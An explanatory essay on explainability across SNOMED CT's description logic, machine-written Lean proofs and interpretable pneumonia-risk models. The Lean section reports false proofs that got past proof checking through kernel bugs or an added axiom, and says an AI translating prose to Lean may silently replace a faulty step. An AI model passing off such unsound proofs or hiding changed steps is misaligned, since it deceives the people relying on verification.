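One concept subsumes another if every instance of the second must be an instance of the first. This has to follow from the axioms. It isn't enough that every patient with one condition in a particular hospital happens to have the other. To make this exact, logicians consider every possible way of assigning a set of things to each concept, and a set of pairs of things to each relation, that makes all the axioms true. Each such assignment is a model. D subsumes C if the set for C lies inside the set for D in every model:

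C ⊑ D if and only if Cᴵ ⊆ Dᴵ for every model I

Small cases are easy to work out by hand. The *Starter Guide* defines the emergency removal of an appendix through a laparoscope, a thin tube with a camera. With simplified names, that definition and the one for emergency procedures are:

EmergencyLaparoscopicAppendectomy ≡ Procedure ⊓ ∃priority.Emergency ⊓ ∃device.Laparoscope ⊓ ∃method.Excision ⊓ ∃site.Appendix

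EmergencyProcedure ≡ Procedure ⊓ ∃priority.Emergency

Any operation that fits the first definition is a procedure with emergency priority, which is all the second definition requires, so it is also an emergency procedure. The reverse does not hold, because in some models there is an emergency procedure on the heart. The first concept therefore belongs below the second in the hierarchy.

A program called a reasoner makes such comparisons for the whole ontology. In *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, Baader, Schulz and colleagues see this as the main advantage of using logic. People who add a concept only have to define it, and the reasoner finds its place in the hierarchy, which is less error-prone than placing each concept by hand.

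### Why the logic has no "all", "or" or "not"

A reasoner has to be fast to do this for hundreds of thousands of concepts, and its speed depends heavily on what the logic can express. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, showed how heavily with a very small language. It had only four ways of building descriptions:

- joining descriptions, as in "male and a person"
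- requiring at least one of something, as in "has a child"
- restricting all of them, as in "all of whose children are doctors"
- narrowing a relation, for example from "child" to "male child"

Without the fourth, subsumption is easy to compute. The algorithm splits both descriptions into parts and checks that each part of the more general one has a counterpart in the more specific one. Its running time grows at most with the square of the descriptions' length, so doubling the length makes the comparison take at most about four times as long.

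This method fails with the fourth. The description "a person all of whose children are doctors" subsumes "a man all of whose children are rich, and all of whose rich children are surgeons", but no single part of the longer description matches "all of whose children are doctors". That follows only from two parts together. Since all the children are rich, the surgeons include all of them, and surgeons are doctors. In longer descriptions, the number of combinations that might matter can grow enormously.

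Brachman and Levesque showed that subsumption probably has no fast algorithm. They translated sentences of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") into descriptions, so that one sentence implies another exactly when the corresponding subsumption holds. A fast algorithm for subsumption would therefore give a fast algorithm for implication, which computer scientists strongly believe does not exist. The problem is co-NP-complete. This result concerns the worst case, and many individual comparisons may still be quick.

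They called this sudden jump in difficulty a "computational cliff" and warned against relying on intuition to locate it. Subsumption stays easy even with two other additions that together look at least as risky, one for counting ("at least two") and one for chaining relations ("child of a child"). Combining them allows descriptions like "a person with at least two grandchildren".

SNOMED CT uses a logic from the EL family, which has "and" and "some" but lacks "all". A reasoner can classify an EL ontology in polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the ontology's size. Baader and colleagues reported that the reasoner Snorocket classified all of SNOMED CT in less than a minute. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Logical Profile Specification* still excludes "all", "or" and "not" because they would slow down both the preparation of releases and hospital software that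 computes subsumption while it runs. Without "not", modellers can't define a closed fracture as a fracture without an open wound. According to the specification, they have to find workarounds for what they can't express.

### How losing a finger became losing a hand

One workaround led to a well-known error. The original EL could not express that "part of" is transitive, meaning that a part of a part is also a part of the whole. A reasoner could not combine the facts that the finger is part of the hand and the hand is part of the upper limb to conclude that the finger is part of the upper limb. But "is a kind of" is transitive in any description logic, so SNOMED CT's modellers used it to imitate "part of".

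To do this, they needed three concepts for each body part. For the hand, they are the entire hand, the hand part (any part of a hand short of the whole) and the hand structure (the hand or any part of it). The modellers then made the finger structure a kind of hand part, and the hand structure a kind of upper limb part. This gives a chain:

EntireFinger ⊑ FingerStructure ⊑ HandPart ⊑ HandStructure ⊑ UpperLimbPart

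Another axiom links every upper limb part to an upper limb by the relation "part of", so the reasoner can now conclude that a finger is part of an upper limb. The reasoner also correctly classifies a finger injury as a hand injury, because any injury site that is a finger structure is also a hand structure.

Amputations are different, because someone who loses a finger hasn't lost a hand. Their definitions should have used the entire finger and the entire hand, but modellers had used the structure concepts. As a result, SNOMED CT implied that every amputation of a finger was an amputation of a hand. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, reproduced the error in a toy ontology of 12 axioms. Four of them are enough to cause it:

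1. AmputationOfFinger ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.FingerStructure
2. AmputationOfHand ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.HandStructure
3. FingerStructure ⊑ HandPart
4. HandPart ⊑ HandStructure ⊓ ∃part-of.EntireHand

The amputation of a finger is an amputation whose site is a finger structure (axiom 1). That site is a hand part (axiom 3) and a hand structure (axiom 4). An amputation at a hand structure is an amputation of a hand (axiom 2).

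Every step is valid. Under axiom 2, removing any part of a hand counts as amputating the hand, so the conclusion is true if the terms mean only what the axioms define. It is false if a doctor reads "amputation of hand" in the ordinary sense. A hospital that searched its records for patients who had lost a hand would therefore also find patients who had lost a finger.

The "structure" concept is an ontological commitment to ignore the difference between a hand and its parts, which is harmless for injuries but wrong for amputations. SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model* treats the "entire" concept as representing the real body part and the "structure" concept as a convenience for grouping. Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues criticized the scheme for mixing two very different relations, "is a kind of" and "part of". It works only if modellers are very disciplined, and later readers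 can't always tell when "is a kind of" actually means "part of".

### Finding the axioms responsible

In the toy ontology, anyone can find the four axioms by hand. The January 2005 release of SNOMED CT, which Baader and Suntisrivaraporn examined, had 379,704 axioms. Finding the axioms behind a conclusion is called axiom pinpointing. The name dates from 2003, but Peñaloza (2019) notes in *Explaining Axiom Pinpointing* that the problem is much older.

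The aim is to find a minimal axiom set for a conclusion, which is a set from which the conclusion follows, but no longer follows if any axiom is removed. The four axioms above are such a set. Without axiom 3, for example, nothing connects the finger to the hand. A conclusion can have several minimal sets of different sizes, so a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest possible.

The simplest way to find a minimal set of axioms that implies a conclusion is to go through the ontology and remove the axioms one at a time, putting each back only if the conclusion no longer follows without it. The axioms left at the end form the set. For SNOMED CT this takes almost 400,000 subsumption tests, and Baader and Suntisrivaraporn's program had not finished after 24 hours.

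Halving worked better. The program splits the ontology in two and tests whether the conclusion follows from either half alone. If it does, the program discards the other half and repeats the procedure. If neither half is enough, the program searches each half for the axioms the conclusion needs while keeping the other available. This took 26 minutes for the amputation error, which is still too slow for someone waiting for an answer.

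The solution was to discard most of the ontology before starting. The program begins with the name AmputationOfFinger and adds every axiom whose left side contains only names it has already reached. It then counts the names on the right side as reached, and repeats this until it can add no more axioms. An axiom with ≡ works in both directions. In the toy ontology, axiom 1 leads to the finger structure, axiom 3 to the hand part and axiom 4 to the hand structure, which adds axiom 2. The program never adds the two axioms about injuries, because nothing leads to the concept of injury. Eight of the 12 axioms remain, and testing these one at a time leaves the four.

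Baader and Suntisrivaraporn proved that this first step never discards an axiom that belongs to any minimal set for the conclusion. In SNOMED CT it left 57 axioms after 0.04 seconds, and the program needed another half second to reduce them to six. The final set has six axioms instead of the toy version's four because SNOMED CT's definitions are more complicated, but the cause was the same misuse of structure concepts.

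They then tried the method on 27,477 of the more than five million subsumptions in the release. On average, it took about a second and found a minimal set of seven axioms. The largest set had 36 axioms, and 78 percent of the sets had ten or fewer. A person can read ten axioms, so the size of an ontology need not prevent people from inspecting a particular conclusion.

About 68 percent of these conclusions had only one minimal set. For the rest, correcting an axiom in one set may not remove the conclusion, because it still follows from another. Finding all the sets is harder, since their number can grow exponentially. *Enumerating Justifications using Resolution* later reported finding all of them for every subsumption in SNOMED CT.

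The number of minimal sets also affects how faithful the explanation is. MYCIN's history tree recorded the rules the program had run, whereas a minimal set comes from a separate search and lists premises without the steps between them. If there is only one minimal set, any valid derivation must have used all of its axioms, but if there are several, the reasoner may have used a different one from the one shown.

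A minimal set also doesn't show which axiom is wrong. If we replace "amputation" with "injury" in the four axioms, we get a minimal set of the same form, but the modellers wanted its conclusion, that an injury to the finger is an injury to the hand. Only someone who knows what an amputation is can tell that the definitions in axioms 1 and 2 are wrong.

Once someone has seen this, the repair is simple. If the definitions use the entire finger and the entire hand, the inference stops, because an entire finger is a kind of hand structure but not a kind of entire hand. Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues proposed a more thorough repair using EL+, a richer logic that can express rules about relations:

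part-of ∘ part-of ⊑ part-of

has-location ∘ proper-part-of ⊑ has-location

The first makes "part of" transitive. The second makes anything located in a part also located in the whole, so an injury to a finger is an injury to a hand. Amputations use a separate relation, has-exact-location, which doesn't carry over from part to whole. With these changes, the structure and part concepts are no longer needed.

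In a test on SNOMED CT's anatomy, this reduced the number of concepts from 54,380 to 18,125 and the reasoner's time from 900 seconds to 19. The richer logic was faster because modellers using the poorer one had needed three times as many concepts. Classification in EL+ still takes polynomial time, so it avoids Brachman and Levesque's cliff. The test covered only the anatomy, though, and definitions elsewhere in SNOMED CT depend on the old concepts. Baader and colleagues found that keeping every old inference about those concepts would require a rule that OWL 2, the standard language for ontologies on the web, does not allow.

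SNOMED CT's logic now includes transitive relations, but the three-concept scheme is still in use. SNOMED International's release notes, *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026), list an update to the file that records which concepts belong together.

### Whether people can follow the axioms

A minimal set contains nothing superfluous, but it can still be hard to follow. Take these three statements:

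- Anything that eats only meatless food is a vegetarian.
- Every vegetarian is an animal.
- Anything that eats something is an animal.

It follows that everything is an animal, including stones. A stone eats nothing, so in logic it counts as eating only meatless food, which makes it a vegetarian and therefore an animal. Each of the three statements looks reasonable and all are necessary, but few people would expect the conclusion. SNOMED CT can't contain this particular problem because its logic has no "all" or "only". That restriction was introduced for speed, but it has also made some explanations easier to read.

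Even if every axiom is necessary, people may do better with less detail. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested this in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, using explanations from answer set programming, a rule-based logic different from SNOMED CT's. They invented rules for classifying flowers, mushrooms and cacti, such as one for whether a cactus grows slowly. For each kind of plant or fungus, participants saw two examples with explanations, then classified six new cases without explanations.

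One group of 19 saw full explanations. For another 19, the researchers clustered details that led to the same result, such as a habitat of "water or mud" instead of one or the other. A third group of 15 saw explanations without the details that were the same in every case, and a fourth group of 44 saw explanations with both changes. (The paper gives a total of 99 participants, but these groups add up to 97.)

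Both groups with clustered details classified more cases correctly than the group with full explanations. Removing details without clustering had no significant effect on accuracy. The group with both changes answered faster than the groups with full explanations and with clustering alone. Saribatur and colleagues attribute the speed to removal. This fits the difference between the group with both changes and the group with clustering alone, but the small group with removal alone was not significantly faster than the group with full explanations. The overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Participants did not find the simplified explanations more useful, and they were not significantly more confident in their answers.

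The experiment tested whether people could apply a rule, which is easier than finding a mistake in one. The removed details were also irrelevant only to the cases in the experiment. In the paper's simplified flower example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. If every flower in the set has spiky leaves, the explanation can omit that condition and still give the right answers. But someone who learned the shorter rule could misjudge whether a flower with smooth leaves has a scent.

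## Machine-written Lean proofs: every step checked, the argument still hard to follow

A person can read the seven or so axioms behind a typical SNOMED CT conclusion, but a mathematical proof may have millions of steps. Somebody can write a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant then checks whether every step follows from what came before. Most mathematicians who use a proof assistant use Lean. In 2026, AI systems wrote Lean proofs of some of the most famous theorems in mathematics. Anyone can inspect any step, but the proofs are far too long for a person to read in full.

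### What the kernel checks

This is a complete Lean proof, adapted from one in the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line states the theorem that, for any propositions p and q, if "p and q" is true, then so is "q and p". The proof starts after the word "by". The line "intro h" assumes "p and q" and names it h, which leaves "q and p" to prove. The next line splits that goal in two, first q and then p. The last two lines prove q from the right half of h and p from the left half.

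Lean turns these commands into a single expression:

fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩

This is a function that takes a proof of "p and q" and returns its two halves in reverse order. In Lean, every proposition is a type, much as "whole number" is a type in other programming languages, and a proof is an object of that type, so Lean checks a proof by checking types. Here h.right has type q and h.left has type p, so the pair has type "q and p", as the theorem requires. If h.left came first, the pair would have the wrong type and Lean would reject it.

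The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks proofs. Nothing else has to be reliable, including an AI system that writes the proof, because the kernel still checks its output. The same theorem has a one-word proof, "grind", a command that makes Lean search for a proof. The kernel accepts the result, but a reader learns nothing from it about why the theorem is true.

Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written kernel used as a second check, accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explained that the disproof had exploited a missing check in Lean and an unrelated bug in an old version of nanoda. He concluded that independent kernels still help, since the false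 proof needed two separate bugs. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) was less impressed. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. But nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so an up-to-date copy should have caught this one.

A false proof can also get around the kernel. The security firm Trail of Bits found a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot, which it describes in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean's logical definition of a text function and the compiled code for it gave different answers. The proof derived a contradiction from this, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean accepted the proof because it used a command that adopts the compiled code's answer as an extra axiom. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends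 on, and this list had four entries instead of the usual three. The list is much cruder than SNOMED CT's minimal axiom sets, but it was enough to expose the false proof.

### Millions of lines

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. A companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, reports that the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, and that the code is not yet in a form suitable for Mathlib.

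Wiles's proof was 129 pages long, so the Lean version has about 100,000 lines for each of his pages. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because Wiles could cite centuries of published work, while the agents had to prove any result they needed that was not already in Mathlib or a few other projects.

The classification of finite simple groups was a larger job. Groups describe symmetries, and every finite group breaks down into simple ones. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, or nearly 2,900 for each page of the original proof.

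This work also found mistakes, most of them small, such as errors in tables, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A Chinese news report, Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), traces the problem to a false claim in a proof Walter published in 1986. Axiom worked with Lyons and Solomon, two experts on the classification, to prove a new theorem that closed the gap.

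In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. About 45 percent came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

On November 20, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with a great deal of help from Claude and accompanied by 17 million lines of Lean. The organizations behind Lean and Mathlib, quoted in Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*, declared their full confidence in it a day later, whereas experts had needed months to check Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

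Checking a proof can take a lot of computing power. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat code, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Whether the statement is the right one

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Xena gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

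∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

The statement looks right, but Lean's natural numbers ℕ include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false and nobody could prove it, so the mistake would come to light. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. If the author had accidentally also required n to be less than 3, no number would meet both conditions. The statement would then be true because there would be no cases to check, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

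It is easy to check that Fermat's Last Theorem was stated correctly. The statement takes one line, and a program confirmed that Anthropic's version matches Mathlib's. The classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that the sporadic groups were defined correctly. He considered the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that they were. If a faulty definition had left a real sporadic group off the list, that group would be a counterexample, and the statement could not be proved. The proof is weaker evidence against a mistake that adds something to the list, because the statement could still be proved unless it also requires everything on the list to be simple.

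Sometimes the code is about a different theorem. Among 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

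Experts can also disagree about whether a formal statement answers the original question. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked the Lean formalization, which is about a million lines long, and were satisfied that it corresponded to the problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit objected that the official description of this prize problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI's model proved. Further checking by Lean could not settle his objection, because it concerns what the theorem states rather than whether the proof is valid.

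### Thurston on what a proof is for

The main idea of the Fermat proof can be summarized in a few sentences. A solution would give rise to an elliptic curve (a curve with a certain kind of cubic equation) with very strange properties. Wiles showed that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then implies that there must be a modular form of a particular, very simple type, but no such form exists, so there is no solution.

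This outline leaves out nearly all the work, but a mathematician who knows it can tell which steps are most important to the argument. The Lean code contains those steps among more than half a million others. The kernel treats Ribet's theorem and a lemma about rearranging a sum alike. MYCIN's Rule 535 had a similar defect on a tiny scale, since its five conditions served different purposes but all had the same form.

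The geometer William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, that the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, and that proving theorems is only one way to advance it. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation, and many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought they wanted to know why the theorem was true, and that few of them seriously doubted it.

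He had also seen theorems fail to spread understanding. Early in his career he proved a series of strong results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and within a few years most other people had left the field. Plenty of good questions remained, but his papers had not conveyed how he thought about the subject. In later work he worked harder to give other mathematicians the background they needed.

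Reactions to the 2026 proofs fit this account. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, told The Next Web (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days*) that we learn nothing about mathematics from Anthropic's result, but a lot about formalization. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only for what people can do with it. They recall that a company used AI to finish a formalization that a team of mathematicians had been working on, of results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. The team found it easier to throw the code away and start again, with AI's help, than to clean it up.

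Correctness matters more when a result is new. OpenAI's model also proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that the result is right because there is a Lean proof, but they call the written proof mostly incomprehensible. Mathematicians therefore know the answer to one of the most famous questions in their subject but have little idea why it is true.

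Thurston also believed that mathematics is reliable mainly because mathematicians think carefully about ideas, and much less because they check formal arguments. The false claim from 1986 counts against this view, since it stayed in the literature for forty years. But the classification theorem turned out to be true, so the experts' understanding of it was better than their written proof.

### Asking, shortening and retelling

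Defenders of formal proofs answer that a proof nobody can read from start to finish may still help people understand the argument. In a set of slides, de Moura argues that formal mathematics is easier to read than an ordinary paper, because a reader can click on any term to see its definition, and AI can explain the proof. This resembles MYCIN's HOW command, which traced a conclusion to the rules behind it, though Lean can trace a result all the way to the axioms. It works best for local questions, such as which lemmas a step depends on. The code does not record which of the 29,511 theorems contain the main ideas.

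AI can also shorten a proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run on Fermat's Last Theorem, in which 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours to write a proof one-seventh as long as the first. They had a head start, including a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas from the first proof. If length is measured in lines, the new proof still has nearly two million. A shorter proof is also not always clearer, as "grind" shows.

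The most promising response to this difficulty is that AI can retell a formal proof in ordinary language. OpenAI's physicists had not released the 1,147-page written proof of the Yang–Mills result, and they did not claim to understand the proof fully. But Woit reports that within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write similar explanations from the code.

Lean's kernel checks a formal proof but not a prose retelling of it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, studied translation in the other direction, from prose to Lean, and separated two tasks. In one, the statement is fixed and the AI may use any proof that Lean accepts. In the other, the AI must translate every definition and argument without changing the meaning. Success at the first task is no evidence that the written proof is right, because the AI may have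 replaced a bad step with a good one without reporting it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not correspond to the written one.

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. That result covers all possible texts and doesn't rule out checking a particular explanation against a particular proof. Every step of a formal proof has a definite meaning, so such a check is at least possible here, whereas nobody could have checked an explanation of Hinton's family network in this way.

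Working mathematicians already use Lean for more than checking proofs. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he uses it to improve his research papers and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model. But an author who formalizes a paper already understands the argument, so this is a much easier case than a proof written by a machine.

### Are symbols becoming an interface?

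The purpose of formal languages may be changing as AI systems take over writing formal proofs. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, people no longer need to write Lean themselves because AI can generate it. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, predicts more generally that as models improve, symbolic methods will matter less for computing answers and more for communication between machines and people.

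Sun starts from the idea that every model of the world leaves things out, and that explicit symbolic reasoning makes up for what is missing. Early AI systems had very sparse models, so they needed a lot of reasoning. Systems that learn from huge amounts of data keep much more information, so they need less reasoning. But human memory and attention have not grown, so people will still need simple symbols to state what they want from a machine and to check what it does. His example is a crossing where all the cars are self-driving. The cars could coordinate without a traffic light, but a pedestrian would still need one.

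Sun's starting point does not fit mathematics. The formal definition of Fermat's problem leaves out nothing relevant, and the theorem follows from Lean's axioms. People needed more than 350 years to prove it because the derivation is hard to find, and a richer description of whole numbers would not have supplied it. Sun also writes that reasoning reconstructs information absent from a model, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that no amount of reasoning can recover what the model never represented. He may mean that reasoning brings out what a model contains only implicitly. If so, a richer model need not reduce the amount of reasoning, since it also has more implications to work out.

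His prediction could be right even if this argument for it fails, and some evidence from 2026 supports it. More than half of OpenAI's papers came without Lean code, so its model could evidently write proofs without formalizing them all. The physicists who assessed the Yang–Mills proof used the formal statement much as Sun describes, to check what a machine had done without following how it did it.

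However, Anthropic reports that writing Lean seems to help Claude find new results, because Claude uses partial formal proofs to test its hypotheses as it works. Avigad and colleagues hope AI systems will eventually do this constantly and discard any reasoning that fails. Used this way, the symbols are part of how the system finds the answer. Sun allows for this, since he expects systems to keep using symbols wherever they help with computation. But in mathematics, better models have so far led to much more symbolic checking.

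The word "interface" also fits only a small part of a Lean proof. People need to read the statement and its definitions, which run to thousands of lines for the finite simple groups. Only the kernel needs to check the other 43 million lines.

Sun also suggests that an explanation need not reproduce a system's internal computation, as long as it helps people understand, predict and trust the system. Leaving steps out can be harmless, as it was in Wallis and Shortliffe's short explanations of kidney stones, which still followed the program's own chain of causes. But people may also come to trust a clear explanation that describes a different argument from the one the system used. In mathematics this does limited damage, because a theorem that has passed the kernel remains proved however badly someone explains it. The Austrian customer who could not get a phone contract had no such guarantee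 that her credit assessment was correct, so a misleading explanation would have kept her from finding out what was wrong with it.

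## Pneumonia risk: a learned model whose mistake could be read

Experts supplied MYCIN's rules, and modellers wrote the definitions in SNOMED CT. A program can also learn its rules from records of past cases, without anyone approving them beforehand. In the mid-1990s, a large project funded by Cost-Effective HealthCare tried several learning methods on the records of patients with pneumonia. The project aimed to predict each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients.

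*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted factors. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

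Another method learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read the rules, and one of them was:

HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

According to this rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Without hospital treatment, their risk is much higher than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate. The records were a surrogate for the risk of patients who got the usual treatment, but the hospital needed to know the risk of patients who stayed at home.

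The developers were sure that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to repair it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received more intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that the developers could change from negative to zero or positive.

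### A sum of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets two decades later with a generalized additive model. Statisticians introduced this kind of model in the 1980s. It gives each variable its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves. Caruana's version also has a few terms for pairs of variables:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, and fⱼ is the curve for variable j. Each fᵢⱼ covers two variables, so a heat map can show it. The total is a risk score, which the model converts to a probability. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no two-variable terms.

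For example, a baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10 percent. The age curve adds 0.35 for an 86-year-old, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If every other term contributes zero, the patient's score and risk are

−2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85

p = 1 / (1 + exp(0.85)) ≈ 0.30

A 40-year-old with the same fever gets −0.27 for age, which brings the risk down to 19 percent. Anyone who can read a graph can see how much of each score came from age and how much from fever. The model calculates the score by adding these contributions, so this explanation is faithful to it.

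*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains how a current version, the Explainable Boosting Machine, learns its curves. The program takes each variable in turn, fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors, and adds the result to that variable's curve. It repeats this cycle many times. It can also look for pairs of variables that improve the predictions. Caruana's pneumonia model had 46 curves and used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

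The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Caruana and colleagues trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also tried the methods on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The table gives the AUC for each. Random forests and boosted trees combine so many decision trees that nobody can follow them.

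| Method | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia records, so the additive model came close to them. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a later talk, calls it as accurate as the best of those networks. The differences between the methods are small, but on these two problems a readable model lost little or no accuracy. Much of the additive model's advantage over logistic regression came from its curves. Medical experts had divided age and other measurements into brackets for logistic regression, and the additive model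 lost about 0.01 when it used the same brackets.

### Editing the asthma term

The new model also learned the asthma pattern. It appeared as a small graph, second in the list after age, with a risk score below zero for patients with asthma. An editor can delete the term or redraw it above zero. Suppose the term contributes −0.3 (an invented figure). If the feverish 86-year-old has asthma, the predicted risk is 24 percent, and deleting the term brings it back to 30 percent. Deletion doesn't change the other curves, or the average score over the training patients, because each term averages zero over those patients.

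Deleting the term still leaves the prediction wrong, because the model then ignores asthma, although an asthma patient at home is in more danger than other patients. The records don't show the correct height for the graph, because hospitals rarely left such patients without intensive treatment. A doctor has to estimate it, which makes this one term a hand-written rule like MYCIN's.

The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues again suspected that these patients had received earlier or more intensive care. Researchers on the 1990s project had not recognized these two problems, although they too had readable models. A readable model gave the developers a chance to find its mistakes, but someone still had to notice that a particular line looked wrong.

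Another graph exposed a fault in the data. The risk curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, a range that covers nearly all healthy adults. The data contained no heart rates in this range. For 91 percent of patients, the recorded heart rate was 0, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it.

Larger models are harder to read, even if each part is as simple as before. The model for returning patients had 4,456 terms, so Caruana and colleagues sorted them by how much each one raised a particular patient's risk. One patient, with a predicted probability of 93 percent, had been admitted 40 times, 19 of them in the past year. The six largest terms for this patient add up to about 1.5 points. Getting from the average risk of 9 percent to 93 percent takes about 5 points, so these six terms account for only about 30 percent of the increase, and the rest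 is the net effect of thousands of smaller terms.

### When a curve misleads

If two variables carry much the same information, a model can divide their effect between them in many ways. For example, each patient's temperature might appear twice in the data, from two thermometers that always agree. A model could add 1 point of risk per degree for the first reading and nothing for the second, or add 3 points for the first and subtract 2 for the second. Its predictions would be identical, but in the second version, a higher reading on the second thermometer seems to protect the patient.

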